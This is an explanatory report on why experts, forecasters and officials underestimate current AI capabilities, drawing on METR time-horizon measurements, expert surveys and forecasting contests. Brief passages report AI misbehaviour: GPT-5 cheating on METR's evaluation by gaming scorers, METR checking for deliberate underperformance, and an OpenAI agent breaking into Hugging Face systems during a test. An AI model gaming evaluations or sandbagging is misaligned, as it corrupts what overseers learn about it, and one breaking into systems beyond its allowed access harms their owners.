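# Why informed observers underestimate what AI systems can already do

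## What the gap between AI capability and belief consists of

The gap between AI capability and belief is the difference between what AI systems can do at a given time and what people think they can do then. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and code, produce text and code, and increasingly operate a computer to carry out whole tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies release new ones every few weeks or months. Researchers, officials, doctors and investors revise their opinions more slowly, and they make decisions based on those opinions.

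Even people who follow AI closely can underestimate systems that already exist. Tom Davidson studies how AI might speed up its own development, and in November 2026 he read an outside assessment of how far this was happening at Anthropic. He then wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI was "already much better at AI research than I had realized". His estimate had risen even though the models were the same as the week before.

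*Capability* is what a model can do under the best practical conditions, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. *Tested performance* is what the model did in one scored test, with one setup. *Usefulness* is how much a capability improves people's results in real work. Researchers often measure it as *uplift*, the improvement in a person's performance that comes from access to AI, compared with a group without it. *Belief* is what an observer thinks about any of these. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date, whether or not the public has access to it. Abilities that existing models have but few people use or know of are usually called a *capability overhang*.

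### From the model to the institution

The company that trains a new model tests it internally, then releases it to everyone, offers it to selected customers or keeps it for its own staff. People without access depend on what the company chooses to tell them. The assessment that surprised Davidson, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is an example. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, unusual access to internal evidence. But Anthropic also had the right to redact, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

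Next, somebody has to test the model. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A language model alone only returns text, so testers run it in a *harness* (or scaffold), software that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process. Staff first adjust the harness on a small group of tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a larger set and check the results for cheating and for runs that hit their computing limit. This takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not measure every model. One 2026 version of the page had no figure yet for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

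Publication and press coverage also contribute to the gap. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a study of academic papers that test language models, illustrates this with an invented composite case. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without tools, web search or a *reasoning mode* (a setting in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers). Their abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", a clinician reads and believes it, and policy documents cite the paper. Nobody in the example behaves unreasonably, but the description of the setup gets left out along the way. Gringras and Salahshoor do not know whether a better model would have passed. A paper's *publication lag* is the distance, in time or capability, between the models it tests and the best available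 ones.

Most people never read such papers and instead encounter AI through products. Companies offer access in tiers, typically a free one with a weaker model or tight limits, and paid ones with stronger models, longer reasoning and more tool use. Someone who tries the free tier has done a real test, but not of the most capable systems. People form judgements from encounters like this, headlines and colleagues' stories, and eventually a ministry, a hospital or a company acts on those judgements. The *awareness lag* is the time between when a capability first exists and when a given group believes it does.

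The gap differs from group to group. AI researchers tend to see models early, at least their own employer's. Specialists in other fields, such as physicians, lawyers and mathematicians, can best judge whether an answer in their subject is right, but they may have little idea which model produced it or with what settings. Professional users, especially programmers, work with current products every day, so they learn a great deal about one setup and one kind of job. Forecasters put probabilities on future events, and a *superforecaster* is a generalist with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Information reaches officials last, largely through briefings, so when their advisers' knowledge is out of date, theirs is too.

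### Why a test score is normally a lower bound

If a model solves a problem that would take an expert a day, it can solve that problem, unless there was some trick. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it is also possible that the instructions were unclear, the harness had a fault, the computing budget ran out, or the scoring program rejected a correct answer. A score on a *benchmark* (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models) is therefore normally a lower bound on the model's ability.

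Careful tests have faults of this sort too. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reviewed its 170 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The usual problems were confusing descriptions, scoring errors, and tasks that a model could pass by gaming the score. METR also ran the same models on the same tasks with two sets of testing software. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes on one and 78 on the other, and the older GPT-4o had 9 minutes and 6. The difference for o3 nearly disappeared on the enlarged task set, so this effect was small. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, more computation or extra training. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the score a test reports and the score the same model reaches with better elicitation. This gap can be large. According to Gringras and Salahshoor's account of earlier METR work, elicitation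 mattered much more than the model version on some tasks.

Memorised answers are an exception to the lower-bound rule. A model trained on a test question and its solution can reproduce the solution without being able to work it out, and its score is then too high. METR keeps most of its tasks private for this reason. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without the 15% or so of tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Although that drop looks suspicious, METR's explanation that a few tasks can swing the result seems right to me as far as the evidence goes. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and nearly all of the drop came from a handful of optimisation problems, a type on which the model did well elsewhere.

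Gamed scoring is the other exception. Models sometimes find ways to make an automatic checker accept a wrong answer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating during METR's evaluation. Human reviewers now check suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. The automated review also looked for the opposite problem, a model doing badly on purpose, and METR judged this unlikely.

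A time horizon is also a less reliable lower bound on capability than a single solved task, because it is an estimate fitted to many successes and failures and can be too high. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

### Three different errors

Davidson had misjudged what AI could already do. In the same passage he wrote that AI was improving faster than he had realised. That is a separate error, because a person can know exactly what AI can do now and still forecast too little progress.

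Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, is an example of an informed observer who underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 she knew that the best measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she guessed 24. Opus 4.6 followed in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The evidence was noisy, with a 95% interval for Opus 4.6 of 5 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time.

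People can also overestimate or underestimate a third thing, how useful a model is. A manager may be right that a model can complete a day-long programming task but wrong that it will save the firm a day. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

An error about the present carries over into forecasts. If someone starts from a horizon that is ten times too short and applies the right growth rate, every later point on the forecast is also ten times too short. But a forecast can be wrong even if the forecaster understands the present correctly. Cotra's forecast, for example, is not evidence that she misjudged January's models. This distinction matters because most studies measure forecasts. Forecasters write down a number and a date that anyone can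 check later, whereas people seldom record what they think today's systems can do. A study of forecasts is therefore only indirect evidence of what people believe about the present, and should be labeled as such.

### How a lag in time becomes a gap in capability

To turn an awareness lag into a gap in capability one needs a measure of how fast capability grows, and METR's time horizon is the most convenient. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of the successful times. Where it has no such times it uses estimates. Models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve to the chance of success p on a task that takes a human time t:

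p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% gives a horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be much shorter. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% but only a little over one hour at 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, though people often misread it as how long the model works. The model is usually several times faster than the human on tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, who needs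 longer than someone who knows the code.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November, found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If a belief was accurate when the observer formed it, it is now too low by

factor = 2^(lag / doubling time)

If the length of the tasks that the best AI models can manage doubles every 3.6 months, a person who assumes that what was true of them a year ago is still true will underestimate that length by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about 10. For beliefs that are six months old, the factor is about 3.

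The answer depends a good deal on the doubling time. METR had earlier found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period from 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which analyzes a different set of machine-learning tasks, finds 4.8 months. Growth is far slower when models must answer without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the horizon in this case is roughly three minutes for frontier models such as GPT-5.5 and doubles about once a year.

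| Measure | Doubling time | Factor after 6 months | Factor after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 3.2 | 10 |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 4.2 | 17 |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| METR, from 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| *WeirdML Time Horizons* | 4.8 months | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Without written reasoning | about 12 months | 1.4 | 2 |

The formula assumes the old belief was accurate when it was formed. Someone who overrated the models of a year ago may be about right today by accident. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but capability rises in jumps as new models arrive. METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its chart in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 a month later. Their horizons on the task set of that time were 173 and 289 minutes. An observer whose beliefs date from the second model is closer to the present by a factor of about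 1.7 than one whose beliefs date from the first, while a month of smooth growth would make a difference of only 1.2.

The factor of 10 is a ratio of horizons, so it would stay the same if every horizon were twice as long as it should be. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% change in the doubling time would change the factor of 10 to between 8 and 13.

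The choice of tasks matters more. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that other work may not have seen the same acceleration. In those two fields a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models on them directly. METR's newer tasks suggest the same limit. METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For work that depends on judgement, nobody has a doubling time to put into the formula, and a year-old opinion may be much less out of date.

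Finally, a time horizon ten times as long does not mean ten times the ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no scale on which each unit means the same improvement, as each degree does for temperature. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that in METR's chart, 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. The step from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Outside that flat range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. The best horizons had already passed the range by late 2025, when they were about three to five hours, so a belief formed then comes from the period of steadily rising difficulty.

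## How expert forecasts compare with what AI had already done

The longest record of what AI researchers expect comes from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley. In 2016 Katja Grace, a researcher there, wrote to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them answered. She listed 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems, and asked how many years it would take for each to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

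Levermore (2023) checked the answers in February 2023. He estimated that the experts had expected AI to reach about 9 of the 32 milestones by then, and judged that it had reached 10. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further off (0.27) or 1.5 times nearer (0.29), so they had no overall lean towards caution. AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and programming and slower in games and robotics, and these errors roughly cancelled out.

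Levermore counted a milestone only if somebody had publicly reached it, which is a stricter test than feasibility. The experts had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by 2022. It had not, but a commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* attributed this mostly to laboratories not seriously trying. Even careful observers disagreed about what ChatGPT could do a few months after it came out. Levermore judged that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would get high marks, because he had found no public example and one teacher had given two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or less. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), judged that it could.

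### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey between 12 June and 3 August 2022, and 738 researchers took part. The new survey kept all the old milestones, including some that AI had already passed, so it incidentally tested whether researchers knew what AI could already do.

In 2022, the median expert forecasts gave future dates for at least two milestones that AI had already reached. The forecast for when AI would "play well enough to win the World Series of Poker" was 2027. In 2019, a program called Pluribus had beaten professional poker players, including a World Series champion, and all three of the judges Alexander relied on agreed that this met the milestone. The forecast for grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects was 2025, but AI had learned to do this by 2021.

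The researchers also underestimated how soon AI would reach milestones that nobody had reached when they answered. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, less than four months after the survey closed, and the judges credited it with five more milestones, which the researchers had put four to ten years away. Alexander used these five to check whether the researchers had been misled by questions about things AI could already do. A sensible person asked such a question may assume it means something harder, but the researchers had no such reason to misread the questions about these five.

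So the researchers gave much the same answers for tasks that AI had done and tasks that it was about to do. Alexander's explanation is that many of them named a number of years that sounds right for something hard but not impossible, without consulting their knowledge of current systems. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years. They would all have moved six years later if this fully explained the answers, and would not have moved if the researchers had held fixed views about dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that, after six years of fast progress, the predicted date for 15 of 18 tasks was later than it had been in 2016.

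The 2023 survey ran from 5 to 24 October, after GPT-4's release, and drew 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. Compared with an earlier survey, dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. The date by which researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers had learned from recent progress or were repeating the old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Answers also depended heavily on wording. Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put even odds 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put them 34 years away. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about the timing. A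 median date that is five years too late is therefore weak evidence that anyone firmly believed something false about current systems.

In 2023, AI researchers still expected AI to take decades to master research mathematics. The first version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported median forecasts of 22 years for proving theorems publishable in top journals and 27 years for solving a long-unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. One of these, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. The survey item required the AI to work without further human input, so that proof does not settle it, but the forecast of 2050 now looks far too late.

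AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. In July 2025, Grace wrote in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that the results "should be out soon". As of January 2026, AI Impacts' blog listed a newer post about the survey's methods, but no results.

### The dispute over the Python item

Writing simple Python code has become a standard example of experts underestimating what AI can already do. In 2022 the median researcher expected AI to be able to code simple algorithms such as quicksort, a common way of sorting a list, by 2025, but Alexander dated the achievement to 2021. *The case for AGI by 2030* cites the corresponding 2023 forecast as evidence that experts are too pessimistic, because AI could probably already do the task.

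The full wording of the item requires the system to write the code when "given only" a specification of what counts as a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts argued that language models do not qualify, because they trained on open-source code that contains quicksort. Levermore replied that "given" refers to what the system receives when it does the task. Another item on the list involves playing the game StarCraft "given a video of the screen", and he saw no reason why that wording should rule out other training.

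Levermore makes the stronger argument about grammar. But the examples of half-sorted lists make little sense unless the system is supposed to work out the method from them, because a model trained on many copies of quicksort wouldn't need them. On Stein-Perlman's reading, the task is to reinvent an algorithm, and 2025 was a defensible answer. The poker milestone doesn't have this ambiguity, so it is a better example.

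### Two forecasting contests

Unlike AI researchers, superforecasters are trained to forecast, but they too underestimated AI progress in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran in mid-2021. They predicted the best AI scores of June 2022 on two benchmarks. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The superforecasters expected about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU, but the actual best scores were 50% and 68%. Steinhardt had expected an even lower score on MATH than they did.

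As Cotra explained in Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* (2023), the whole jump on MATH came from a single paper, about a model called Minerva, published one day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, the same as when the benchmark came out, and a forecast of 13% would have looked generous. Anyone who believed in early June 2022 that AI was hopeless at mathematics had read the literature correctly but was wrong, because Minerva already existed and had not yet been published.

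The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was much larger, with 169 participants between June and October 2022. Some were superforecasters and others were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, four of which concerned AI performance. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. QuALITY is a test of reading long texts, and the Olympiad is the yearly world contest for school students.

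| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages are 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. But better language models drove all four results, so a single mistake, underestimating language models, would have made a forecaster wrong on all four.

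The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. So general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their caution about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules, assuming no change and continuing the current trend. The median of many forecasts did considerably better, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. The comparison covers all the resolved questions, and the simple rules did well partly because many of those questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have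 produced a terrible forecast for MATH. MATH also had hardly any trend to extrapolate in 2021, when the paper introducing it reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew. Trend extrapolation is much harder to beat for a quantity that is already climbing steadily, like METR's time horizon.

### Two cases from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began surveying a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so they had thought about their answers. One early question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60% chance, little more than a year before the Riemann proof.

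In two other cases, the dates are so close that the model that contradicted the experts' forecast may already have existed when they made it. The first concerns LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems.

- 20 November 2025: the survey opens. The best models have each solved one problem out of 15.
- 11 December 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5.2.
- 20 December 2025: the survey closes. The median expert expects a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.
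- Soon afterwards: GPT-5.2 scores 33%.

The model was therefore public for the last nine days of the survey, and OpenAI must have been testing it before that. A system that could reach the score the panel expected for 2030 probably already existed when most of them answered. But nobody on the panel could have looked up its score on this benchmark, which may not have been measured yet. The institute's staff concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

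A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* objected that the score rests on 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than the earlier models combined, which is a less dramatic step than the jump from 7% to 33% suggests. The objection is partly right. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, and a 95% interval around five out of 15 runs from roughly 15% to 58%. But the question was about the best published score. The problem set changes over time and later scores may be lower, but the institute will still resolve the 2026 question at 33% or more. Not everyone on the panel missed by so much, as a quarter of the superforecasters expected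 at least 60% by 2030.

The second case concerns METR's time horizon, at the stricter standard of 80% success.

- April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and gives it to selected organisations only.
- 20 April 2026: the survey opens, with the longest measured 80% horizon at 1.5 hours.
- 8 May 2026: METR publishes a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.
- 11 May 2026: the survey closes. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 are 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

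METR needs at least a week or two to test a model, so Mythos Preview existed for much of the time panelists were answering. Its score was published three days before the deadline. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was already too low when the survey closed.

The question stays open until 31 December 2026. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November, a horizon of 3.1 hours would pass 3.4 hours in about two weeks and reach about 14 hours by the end of the year. The 14-hour figure is only a rough guide because METR calculated that rate for the 50% horizon, but the experts' median allowed for almost no improvement from new models in the remaining seven months.

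The forecast was too cautious even from the old starting point of 1.5 hours. To reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months, which is slower than METR's trend since 2019, the slowest it has published. The same survey asked when an AI would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success, and the median expert answered 2030. Even at the since-2019 rate of one doubling every 196 days, the horizon would reach eight hours in the summer of 2027 starting from 1.5 hours, or in early 2027 starting from Mythos Preview. Expecting the existing trend to continue would therefore have changed the median answer by two or three years, while knowing the current horizon would have changed it by only about half a year.

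Superforecasters, the more cautious group in 2022, gave 2028. They had also revised their views more than the experts had. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale up to 10, first in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20.

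### A group that did better

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, and Epoch AI later scored the forecasts. Most respondents followed the organisers on social media or by newsletter. Nearly three quarters said they had some experience in AI, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030. Cotra, whose forecast for 2026 was far too low, came third.

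| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
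| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The respondents did well. They were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and clearly too low only on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue. They also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. Their RE-Bench forecast may look more accurate than it was, because the result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and nobody had run Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2. Still, the respondents, mostly junior enthusiasts, came much closer on benchmarks than the tournament's superforecasters had. Their questions were easier in one respect, since they covered only the year ahead, but the respondents also expected fast progress, and progress in 2025 was fast. Those who expected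 human-level AI by 2030 did no better than the rest.

The best known score on FrontierMath was 2% until OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, in the middle of the survey. Binksmith and his colleagues guessed that o3's score was about 24%, allowing for its cost. This was already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025, so forecasts made in early December for a year ahead were too low even for a model that OpenAI had already built. The overall median of 40% was accurate in large part because of people who answered after the announcement.

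### Stale baselines

Part of a forecasting error can come from an outdated starting figure, or stale baseline, and the rest from misjudged growth. For quantities that multiply, the two parts separate neatly:

outcome / forecast = (true start / assumed start) × (true growth / assumed growth)

On the revenue question, for example, the organisers gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI number in it dated from August 2024. By the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. Respondents expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, and it grew by a factor of about 4.8. The outcome was 1.9 times the forecast, with about half of the error due to the old starting figure (a factor of 1.36) and half to underestimated growth (a factor of 1.4). Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion by calculating that the right starting figure and threefold growth, the top of the range that many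 respondents mentioned, would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, which is closer but still far too low.

Something similar happened with Cybench. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The organisers did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. Respondents forecast 62%, a rise of 27 points, and the result was 82%. Adding the same rise to 45% gives 72%, so the low starting score explains half of the 20-point error. Respondents underestimated progress by the other 10 points. Epoch AI found from their written reasons that some had not extended the trend at all, and that many expected companies not to publicise high scores in hacking.

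A wrong baseline can also be too high. When o3 came out, respondents to the SWE-bench Verified question saw a new best score of 71.7%. Binksmith and his colleagues later decided not to count it because, by their account, the model had five attempts at each problem. They put the best valid score that December at 62%. Some respondents had started from about 72% and argued that the benchmark would soon be saturated. This may partly explain why SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark on which the group's forecast was too high, a result that puzzled Epoch AI.

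The baseline was more out of date for the time horizon. Mythos Preview's time horizon is 3.1 hours, about twice the 1.5-hour baseline from when the survey opened. If the experts had started from 3.1 hours and expected the same proportional growth, their median forecast would have been about seven hours instead of 3.4.

The AI Digest has since launched a survey for 2026, announced in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The survey's questions will resolve after the year ends.

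### How much is misjudgement of the present

Very little of this evidence directly tests what experts think AI can do now. The milestones that AI had already passed by the summer of 2022 do test this, and the researchers were plainly wrong about them, by up to eight years in the case of poker. But there are only a few such milestones, one is disputed, and the researchers may have been guessing more than reporting a belief.

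More often, experts were wrong about what AI could already do because a company or laboratory had not yet announced what it had. This happened with Minerva, o3 and probably GPT-5.2. Such errors are hard to call bad judgement, but an official who relied on these experts would still have been misinformed.

Where the data separate the effect of an outdated starting point from that of underestimated growth, as with revenue and Cybench, the starting point explains about half of a one-year miss. It should explain less over longer periods, because its effect stays the same size while an error about growth compounds. If a quantity doubles every four months but a forecaster expects it to double every seven, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year and 14 after three. The errors in the tournament's three-year forecasts and the panel's 2030 date for eight-hour tasks therefore come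 mostly from underestimating growth, and the same is probably true of most of the other misses on record.

That estimate is less firm than it could be because organisers usually print the current best score next to the question. This improves the forecasts but hides what respondents believed beforehand. A panel could find out by asking its members to write down what they think the best model scores today before showing them the answer.

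## What policymakers and the public believe AI can do

Surveys of officials and the general public rarely show the current best score next to the question, as forecasting surveys usually do, so respondents' answers are closer to what they already believed. But few of these surveys include questions about what AI can do now. Most cover how people feel about AI, how they use it, how governments should regulate it or what it will do in the future.

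### National security practitioners

The most detailed evidence on officials comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports how 111 national security practitioners answered more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals, and 87% worked or had worked for the US government. The Future of Life Institute funded the survey. This nonprofit is behind a public call to prohibit superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

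Only a handful of the questions concern the present. "Agentic" AI carries out a series of steps on its own.

| Statement about AI now | Who answered | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| It can infer sensitive information from open-source data | everyone | 87% |
| Agentic AI can help experts with analysis | 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts | 95% |
| Agentic AI can find software vulnerabilities by itself, faster than experts | same | 92% |
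| Agentic AI can match human experts on specific cyber tasks | same | 82% |
| It already meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapons development | 25 people, mostly weapons experts | 33% |

The cybersecurity answers fit the measurements of the time. The best score on Cybench, the set of professional hacking contests, had reached 82% by the end of 2025. Anthropic had limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. So these respondents show no sign of an awareness lag, and on finding flaws they may have been slightly ahead of the public evidence.

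The 87% figure is less informative. Much older models could also infer sensitive information from public data, so a person whose knowledge stopped in 2024 would give the same answer as someone up to date.

The bioweapons question mixes capability with risk. Respondents broadly accepted that AI can design pathogens, but many thought that growing, storing and spreading them was the hard part. A respondent could therefore understand the models accurately and still deny that AI had raised the risk. OpenAI had raised its rating of such risks to "high" in 2025, so at least one developer's judgement supported the third of respondents who said "already".

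The press release and an adviser to the project each overstated one of these results. The press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes near-unanimous agreement that current models can infer "classified information", but the report's finding was about "sensitive information". According to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the adviser said at the launch event that 70% thought AI already increased bioweapons risk. In fact, 33% thought so, and another 37% expected it to within two or three years.

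The survey's timing matters too. It opened just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 halfway through. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models' time horizon would have grown by a factor of about 1.6 between the first answer and the last. Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, said that many respondents had needed to update their own predictions in the previous few months. She added that several major incidents came after the survey closed, and was sure they would have influenced the results. In one, during a test, an OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

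The 111 respondents are not typical officials, since the institute invited 350 people through professional networks and recommendations, and 85% of those who answered work on AI risks or opportunities. They thought their colleagues were badly behind. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote, and several described a government months behind the state of the art. This evidence is second-hand, and the question encouraged such answers by asking for the most significant gap in the community's understanding. One respondent instead thought that leaders overestimate current AI and underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment.

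Others called today's systems too error-prone to rely on without detailed human checking. This view is compatible with the measurements, because time horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%, and even an 80% success rate may be far too low for an intelligence analyst.

### Other surveys of officials

Other surveys of officials contain very little about present capability. In a poll of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the research firm Penta Group, 27% said AI informs their views on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 (Hawkins, *AI use surges among policymakers*, 2026). Forty Ohio legislators answered six questions about AI use and policy (Axios, *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*, 2026). In a survey of congressional aides, 57% wanted a combination of federal and state rules (Institute for Family Studies, *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional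 Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid*, 2026).

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) is slightly more relevant, because many of the local officials surveyed said they felt poorly informed. But the survey dates from 2022 and 2023 and covered AI's future effects and regulation. There is still almost no data on what legislators think current models can do.

### How the public thinks AI works

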